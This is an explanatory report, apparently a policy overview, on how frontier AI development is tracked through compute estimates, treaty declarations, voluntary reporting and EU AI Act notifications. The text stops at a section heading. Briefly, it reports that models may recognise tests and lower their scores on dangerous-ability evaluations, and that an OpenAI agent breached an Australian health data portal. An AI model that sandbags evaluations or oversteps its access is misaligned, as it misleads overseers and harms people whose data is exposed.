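# How the World Tracks Who Is Developing Advanced AI

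## What there is to track, and who could track it

No treaty requires states to declare their advanced AI projects, and no international agency keeps a register of them. Anyone who wants to know which companies and governments are building the most capable systems has to piece it together from company announcements, legal filings, chip sales, satellite images and, for those with access, secret intelligence. These systems, called frontier models, are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer trains such a model on specialised chips, which run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well on a wide range of tasks.

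International oversight has so far only been proposed. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They urged UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as worded in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call is not binding and creates no agency. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to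 The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Researchers have sketched what such a body might do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), along with a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power would check that notice before granting access. No state has signed up to either plan.

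Much of the vocabulary comes from arms control. A declaration is a statement by a state or company of what it has or does, made under a treaty, a law or a voluntary scheme. Verification means checking a declaration or commitment without relying on the word of the party that made it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the purpose of verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules, usually by detecting violations. IAEA inspectors, for instance, compare nuclear plants with the designs states have submitted, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar check for hidden rooms in data centres. National technical means are a state's own ways of observing another state without its consent, such as satellites and intercepted signals. They work without a treaty,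 so a good deal of tracking relies on them at present.

### Five questions in one

"Who is working on advanced AI?" combines several questions that call for different evidence, so an observer may be able to answer one well and another not at all. A satellite image can show a building with enough cooling equipment for tens of thousands of chips, but not whether the tenant is a chatbot company or an army. Testing a downloaded model reveals a fair amount about its abilities but almost nothing about where its developer trained it.

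| Question | Evidence that bears on it most directly | What often stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the developer? | Company announcements, reports to regulators, cloud providers' customer records | The tenant of a rented data centre |
| Where does the computing happen? | Satellite images, building permits, news reports | Sites underground or inside other industrial buildings |
| How much computing is there? | Chip sales, power supply, cooling equipment | Smuggled chips, and the share of a site that trains models |
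| How capable are the models? | Papers, public tests, downloadable models | Models that the developer has not released |
| What are the models for? | Contracts, budgets, declarations, intelligence reports | Military use of a civilian model |

Capability is hard to measure, even with full access to a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could lower their scores on tests of dangerous abilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure a country's lead in AI among its open research questions. A model's purpose is also hard to establish, because a general-purpose model has no single use. An observer has to look at its customers and their contracts to learn what it is for.

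### Why computing capacity became the usual proxy

Most attempts at tracking start with computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rates compute high on every property that matters to a regulator. Outsiders can detect compute, because thousands of chips fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power, and they can count it. Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The paper rates data and algorithms as hard to detect, and talent as hard to quantify, because nobody has a reliable way to add up researchers' abilities.

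AI chips are also easier to track because a few companies dominate their supply chain. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a single company has at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps: the Dutch firm ASML in the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC in leading-edge manufacturing, and the American firm Nvidia in AI chip design. Someone with information from a few companies can therefore learn roughly how many AI chips are made each year, though not where they all end up.

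The counting relies on two units. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of hardware capacity equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology* that it converts other chips to H100e by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second by 1.979 × 10^15, the H100's own figure. AI chips are usually found in an AI data centre, which is one or more neighbouring buildings under one chip owner or operator, filled with chips specialised for AI.

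### A run at a legal threshold

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed. The sum is then:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 × 10^10 H100-seconds ≈ 146,000 H100-days

The run takes about 15 days with 10,000 chips and about 73 days with 2,000. Training with 16-bit numbers takes roughly twice as long, because an H100 processes them at about half the speed.

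An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 10,000 chips need about 13 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by a further 1.2 to 1.4 for the rest of the building, which brings the total to between 17 and 20 megawatts. A real system uses a similar amount of power per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, a supercomputer belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 15 megawatts for 10,000. The slower run on 2,000 chips would need about 4 megawatts.

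A training run at the legal threshold can therefore fit in a modest building. Epoch AI acknowledges that its searches of news, permits and satellite images may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Many governments and large companies could afford a data centre for such a run. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, and at the same price per chip, 10,000 chips would cost about $350 million. Epoch AI's average cost for a complete data centre implies a total of around $550 million.

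However, the threshold is far below what the leading supercomputers can do. At the same 40% utilisation, Colossus could finish the run in under a day, and in 90 days it could perform more than 10^27 FLOP. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. To match the largest known training runs, a hidden project would need a site many times bigger than the one in this example, with a correspondingly bigger power connection.

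### What a count of chips misses

Satellites can't detect research ideas, which steadily reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After one year, the run of 146,000 H100-days would shrink to about 49,000 at the low end and about 2,400 at the high end, which 100 chips could finish in under a month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at a factor of four to five, with error bars from no reduction to a factor of ten. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers by how far it had got with limited hardware.

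Small projects may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the progress to methods that help mainly at large scale. Developers using the most compute gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers saw progress closer to that of the hardware itself. If this is right, a small covert programme (one whose existence or scale its sponsor tries to hide from other states) could not simply wait for better algorithms to make up for its lack of chips.

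A developer can also get comparable abilities with much less compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It can fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1% of the original training compute, or let a finished model work for longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives all of these as reasons why training compute is becoming a less useful guide to risk. Copying a model takes even less compute, and someone who steals a copy needs no training site. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest downloadable models occupy only about a terabyte.

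Even a complete map of chips would not show who uses them. Many of the systems in Pilz and colleagues' dataset are available remotely, so a developer may use a machine in another country. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud firms, and Epoch AI says the arrangements for particular sites are often secret. Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites, a technique that is improving. Barnett and Scher judge that outsiders' visibility is probably high as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but add that this could change. The evidence seems to support them, and suggests that compute is a good indicator of who can train the largest models but a much poorer one of who has a dangerous model.

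### Four kinds of developer

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on who is developing the AI. Companies such as DeepSeek and France's Mistral release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often with a technical paper. Outsiders can then test what these models do, although the developer can no longer track who uses them.

Other companies keep their best models private, or sell access while keeping the weights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the developers set themselves. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. Outsiders can therefore see little of a model between its completion and its release, and the company decides how long that period lasts.

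State-backed laboratories and programmes tend to advertise themselves, since they are meant partly to bring prestige and investment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that most G20 countries had a budget line for "sovereign AI" by 2026, but that only a handful of countries have what it takes to build competitive frontier models. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that India's national AI mission has a budget of more than 103 billion rupees for computing, models and education, and that Japan has put $1.5 billion into AI semiconductors. Announced budgets are weak evidence of results. Much of the money goes to adapting and deploying models rather than to competing at the frontier.

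Military and classified projects are the hardest to see. Barnett expects that states may keep large numbers of chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone count them. A state that has no such project cannot easily prove this to a rival without opening its military data centres. But few people are able to advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them at once without being noticed.

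These categories overlap. One company can publish a small model, hold back its best one and work for a defence ministry. The overlap complicates the often-quoted figure that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives that share, along with a count of 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Such a count would miss classified models, so these figures cover only the visible part of the field.

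### The watchers

Intelligence agencies have the widest reach. They can combine national technical means with human sources and stolen documents, and only they have a mandate to look for what others are hiding. They publish little, so outsiders can rarely check their conclusions.

Regulators can demand answers, but only from developers within their jurisdiction. Under the AI Act, the European Commission also draws on a panel of independent experts. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand how fast the technology is changing.

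Independent researchers work from public records and commercial satellite images, and they publish their methods and error margins. Their coverage, the estimated share of all relevant activity that a source captures, is improving but partial. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its map of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

International bodies have the weakest powers. The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence and reports to governments, but it has no inspectors and cannot compel a developer to hand over records. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the main international talks on governing AI.

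## What states tell each other under treaties and international agreements

Governments have agreed on many texts about AI since 2023, but they mostly share only descriptions of safety practices, notices of refused exports and statements of principle. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. States do declare what they have under two older treaties, one on nuclear weapons and one on biological weapons, and these treaties show how much a declaration can reveal.

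### Nuclear and biological declarations

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every member without nuclear weapons to place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The state declares its whole stock and then reports every change. Each plant also takes stock at regular intervals, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

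Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180. Its records show 520 kilograms. If the plant finds only 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. They weigh and sample the material themselves, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount a state might need for one bomb.

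This bookkeeping works only for material inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared. More than 140 states have brought it into force. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept full safeguards, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer.

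The Biological Weapons Convention has about 190 parties but no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly forms on high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between researchers. In 1991 they added biodefence programmes, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Roughly six in ten parties have sent in the forms in recent years, up from about four in ten in the early 2010s. Nobody verifies the forms, and many states let only other governments read theirs.

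The Soviet Union submitted such forms while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union collapsed. An unverified form can be false, but it gives rivals a written statement to compare with their own intelligence, and a state that lies on it risks someone later proving the lie. States have no equivalent system for declaring their work on AI, even an unverified one.

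| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nearly all states without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material | IAEA inspectors |
| Biological weapons forms | About six in ten of some 190 parties | Laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks | Nobody |
| Hiroshima AI reports | About 44 organisations | Their own risk practices | Nobody checks the substance |
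| Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include the US, UK, EU and Japan | Steps taken to apply the treaty | The other parties discuss reports |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Refused exports and some licences | Nobody |
| Military AI declarations | 35 to about 60 states, depending on the text | Whatever each state chooses | Nobody |
| US-China incident channel | Two states | Serious AI incidents | Not settled |

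### The Hiroshima reports

The closest thing to a declaration in AI comes from companies. In 2023 the G7 governments, under Japan's presidency, agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code's 11 actions into a voluntary questionnaire. It launched the first version in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and a simpler second version in May 2026.

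By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both rounds, so about 44 organisations from 11 countries have taken part, none of them Chinese. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. The rest came from Canada, South Korea, Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania.

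The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, because the scheme is open to organisations that only use AI. The OECD designed the second version partly to attract small firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to OECD (2026). Mistral, one of Europe's leading developers, made the pledge but had not published a report by the end of November.

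The second version, the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, contains some questions whose answers might interest a foreign government. A company has to describe who decides whether to release a model and what evidence that person needs. It also states how it defines an unacceptable risk, whether a national AI safety institute takes part in its testing, and how it protects model weights from theft. But the questions concern practices, and a company does not have to list its models, the compute it used to train them, the location of its chips or its unreleased projects. The largest size category is "250 or more employees", which covers both OpenAI and a medium-sized bank.

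Nobody checks whether the answers are accurate. Under the first version's rules, the OECD secretariat confirmed that an organisation came from an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but did not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD now publishes reports without reviewing or verifying them, and makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own report. It also tells participants to leave out confidential information, which would rule out most details of an unreleased model. The reports help outsiders compare how companies say they manage risk, but they add very little as a way of finding developers, since the leading companies that take part were already well known.

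### A binding treaty with a gap for defence

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but not China or Russia. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. This had not happened by the end of 2025.

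Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report what it has done to apply the treaty. No reports are due before 2028. They will cover laws and policies, such as remedies for people harmed by an AI system. Each party must also declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures to deal with them. Parties don't have to name any developer or model in the report or the declaration.

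Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence excludes most of the activities a rival state would want to know about. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems that are not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could therefore comply with the treaty while running a classified project to develop frontier AI, and a company could train a model for months before the treaty applied.

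### Notices of refused exports

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996, exchange secret information about particular buyers. They keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). When a member refuses to license the export of a sensitive dual-use item to a non-member, it notifies the others, normally within 30 to 60 days. The notice gives the item, the quantity, the intended user and the reason for refusal. A member that later approves essentially the same sale must report that too. This makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to get the item from another.

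Such notices could expose an AI project early, because a buyer has to ask for equipment before it can use it, but the arrangement has several gaps. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any change. The lists also rate computers by their speed with 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train AI models mainly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The 2022 American limits on AI chips are national rules outside the shared lists. Because the notices are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has ever revealed an AI developer.

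### Military declarations

Two sets of voluntary texts cover military AI, which the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. These states promise legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, thorough testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to release "appropriate" information about how they do this, but each state decides what is appropriate. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration.

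The other series of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a short call to action. About 60 states endorsed a longer "blueprint" in Seoul the next year, this time without China. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, Reuters reported. Signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The principles encourage states to share information, where security allows, about their national oversight of military AI.

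Washington and Beijing have since reached a narrower understanding. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also not defined a major operation or the kind of human involvement they mean. The promise does not require either side to disclose which military AI systems it has, so a state could keep it and still have a large secret programme.

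### Scientists and testers

At the United Nations, governments have so far chosen to share general knowledge about AI. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and limited both to non-military matters. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UN scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments use the Dialogue to compare policies, without having to report on their own projects. The panel has no inspectors, so it cannot identify hidden developers.

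The international network of AI safety institutes deals more directly with AI models, since the institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects its focus on methods.

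Members have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model. The first test used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. This helped make tests comparable but could reveal nothing about who was developing what. Some institutes examine models before release under arrangements with individual companies, though membership of the network does not oblige them to share what they learn with other members.

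### The US-China incident channel

The most significant new arrangement of 2026 involves the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced models. In Beijing in May, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency".

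The Chinese commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue between China and the United States under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had held an earlier round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Five days after the New York meeting, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match closely, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

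Both sides promised another exchange in November. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The officials' dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that session took place or whether the channel is working.

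Shortly before the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also had not published a definition of an incident. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested that incidents could include an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, or unexpected behaviour during research. One of them, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

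A recent breach supports Triolo's point. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A government can hardly warn a rival promptly about an event its own companies have not reported to it.

Earlier hotlines also give reason for caution. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the two countries do not need to trust each other first for an alert system to work, and only have to recognise that they share certain dangers.

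### Reporting an incident and declaring a programme

Even a hotline that worked perfectly would reveal little about who is developing advanced AI. States use incident reports to tell each other promptly about a single event, so that an accident is not mistaken for an attack. Declarations, by contrast, require states to report regularly on what exists, even if nothing has happened that year.

Nuclear law handles information about accidents separately from information about capabilities. A 1986 convention, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a party to notify others quickly of an accident whose radioactive release could harm another country. The notice gives the time, the place and the likely release. Other states rely on the separate safeguards system to learn how much plutonium the country holds. The forms that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention combine both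 kinds of information, with one part for disease outbreaks and another for laboratories and biodefence programmes.

If an agent from a Chinese laboratory accidentally disabled an American hospital, Beijing could use the new channel to tell Washington that nobody had ordered an attack and to explain how to stop the agent. It would not have to disclose how many chips the laboratory has or which other models it is training. Neither government would use the channel to report a covert programme that never caused an accident outside its own facilities.

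An incident report could still expose a secret by accident. If the agent ran on a model that Washington had never heard of, the warning would reveal that the model exists. That gives a government a reason to delay the message or leave out the most revealing part. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Bessent expected the dialogue to go slightly beyond accidents, with the two countries also exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods might show each country what dangers the other is looking for, but it would not require either to share results, let alone a list of the models it had tested.

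### Wider proposals in November 2026

Other governments and companies tried to extend the idea of shared warnings. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China, the two governments with the most to declare, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

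Two weeks later António Guterres asked for a global framework, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The independent oversight he wants would go beyond the scientific panel's current role, but his request does not bind any government.

Britain made the most recent proposal on 30 November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a compact could include the states that stayed out of the Paris Call. If disclosure covered only risks and incidents, the compact would not require governments to disclose what they are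 building.

### An atomic agency for AI

Several proposals would go further and create a body with the power to check. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an authority like the IAEA that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues preferred an organisation that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Certified countries would refuse to trade in AI-related goods with countries that failed certification. The plan does not cover military AI.

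Belfield sets out the most detailed path to an agency. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint testing of frontier models. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also spread the benefits of the technology. A separate agreement would put pressure on countries to join by allowing only those with a certified system of regulation to import the most advanced chips. The network has made a modest start on joint testing, but states have taken none of the later steps.

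Belfield considers the supply chain the best argument for the nuclear comparison. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. An agency could track chips from the factory through each change of owner, much as the IAEA tracks plutonium. Belfield also expects frontier training to become so expensive that inspectors could concentrate on five to ten companies.

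Critics can reply that tracking chips would work less well than tracking plutonium. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is roughly fixed by physics, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. An agency would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites. It could also account for every chip in a country and still miss a stolen model. Belfield concedes part of this, saying that the case for these institutions would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

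Peaceful and military uses of AI are also harder to separate. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a level suitable for bombs is a warning sign. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable sign of military use, so inspectors might have to examine customers, contracts and confidential software. Companies and defence ministries would resist that more strongly than a count of their machines.

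The most serious difficulty is political. Nuclear inspectors mainly check states that have promised not to build weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers keep their military programmes closed to inspection. An AI agency on the same model would exempt the United States and China. It would be of little use without inspecting them, because their programmes matter most, but neither has shown any willingness to allow it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

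Supporters of an agency can answer that the nuclear system also grew slowly. States founded the IAEA in 1957, brought the non-proliferation treaty into force in 1970 and only in 1997 gave inspectors stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. Belfield likewise allows years or decades for the AI version, which may be too long given how fast AI is advancing. The biological weapons forms are probably the better precedent for the next few years. Yearly declarations of large data centres and training runs would need no inspectors, and even unverified they would give other states specific claims to compare with their satellite images and chip records.

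## What AI developers must report to governments

Yearly declarations between states would depend on what each government knows about its own developers, and most governments don't legally require developers to report to them. Where such laws exist, they mostly require reports when a company offers a model to the public or when something goes wrong. The European Union can also require notice while a developer is still training a model. The United States had a similar rule from 2023 until January 2025.

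Several of these laws use training compute as a threshold. The EU sets it at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and South Korea set it at 10^26. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 15 days to reach the EU threshold and 146 days to reach the other. China's rules depend on whether the public can use a service, regardless of how much compute went into it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
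|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Summaries of training data, but no confirmed list of models |
| US order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | Training above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large computing cluster | Commerce Department | Nothing |
| US framework of 2026 (voluntary) | A planned release | Federal government | Nothing official so far |
| California's SB 53 | Release or internal use of a model above 10^26 FLOP, or a serious incident | Office of Emergency Services | Safety plans and release reports |
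| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |
| China's generative AI rules | A service open to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Names of services and companies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A model above 10^26 FLOP that meets further tests | Ministry of Science and ICT | Nothing |

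### The EU's notification duty

The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that only the most advanced models pose. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), the law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*).

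Because of the second condition, the European Commission should in principle learn of a large model months before any customer does. A company has to reserve chips and power well in advance, so it normally knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run begins. Under the guidelines, developers should make that estimate before the main training run.

The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, mostly by giving the compute figure and explaining how the developer arrived at it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission then decides. Open-source developers must also submit a notice, and a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers also keep a technical file on each model's design, training and energy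 use, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see.

Many companies have agreed to supply more by signing a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to sending the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model before it goes on sale. They also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for the theft of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

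A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that is small or specialised. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a model that designs proteins and took about 10^24 FLOP to train. They judge that it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the Act lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider. But the model must first count as general-purpose, which under the guidelines usually means that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. ESM3 does not meet the language condition because it generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

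The guidelines also limit what the European Commission learns about modified models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of that compute, so the Commission's records don't list most modified versions of downloaded models under the companies that made them.

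### The missing public list

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list appears to be public. An unofficial legal website reports that the Commission listed three models in May 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The Commission must know of many models, since *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, says its AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025. Outsiders cannot tell which developers have sent notices or for which models.

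The nearest public substitute is the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish. In August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 of these summaries and believed that about 20 more were due. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab had to search hard for some of the summaries and often could not tell which models a summary covered.

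AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and several others had recently released models. European filings therefore cover American companies fairly well but Chinese companies very poorly. Part of the gap may close later, because the European Commission says models on the market before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027.

### How the EU has used its new powers

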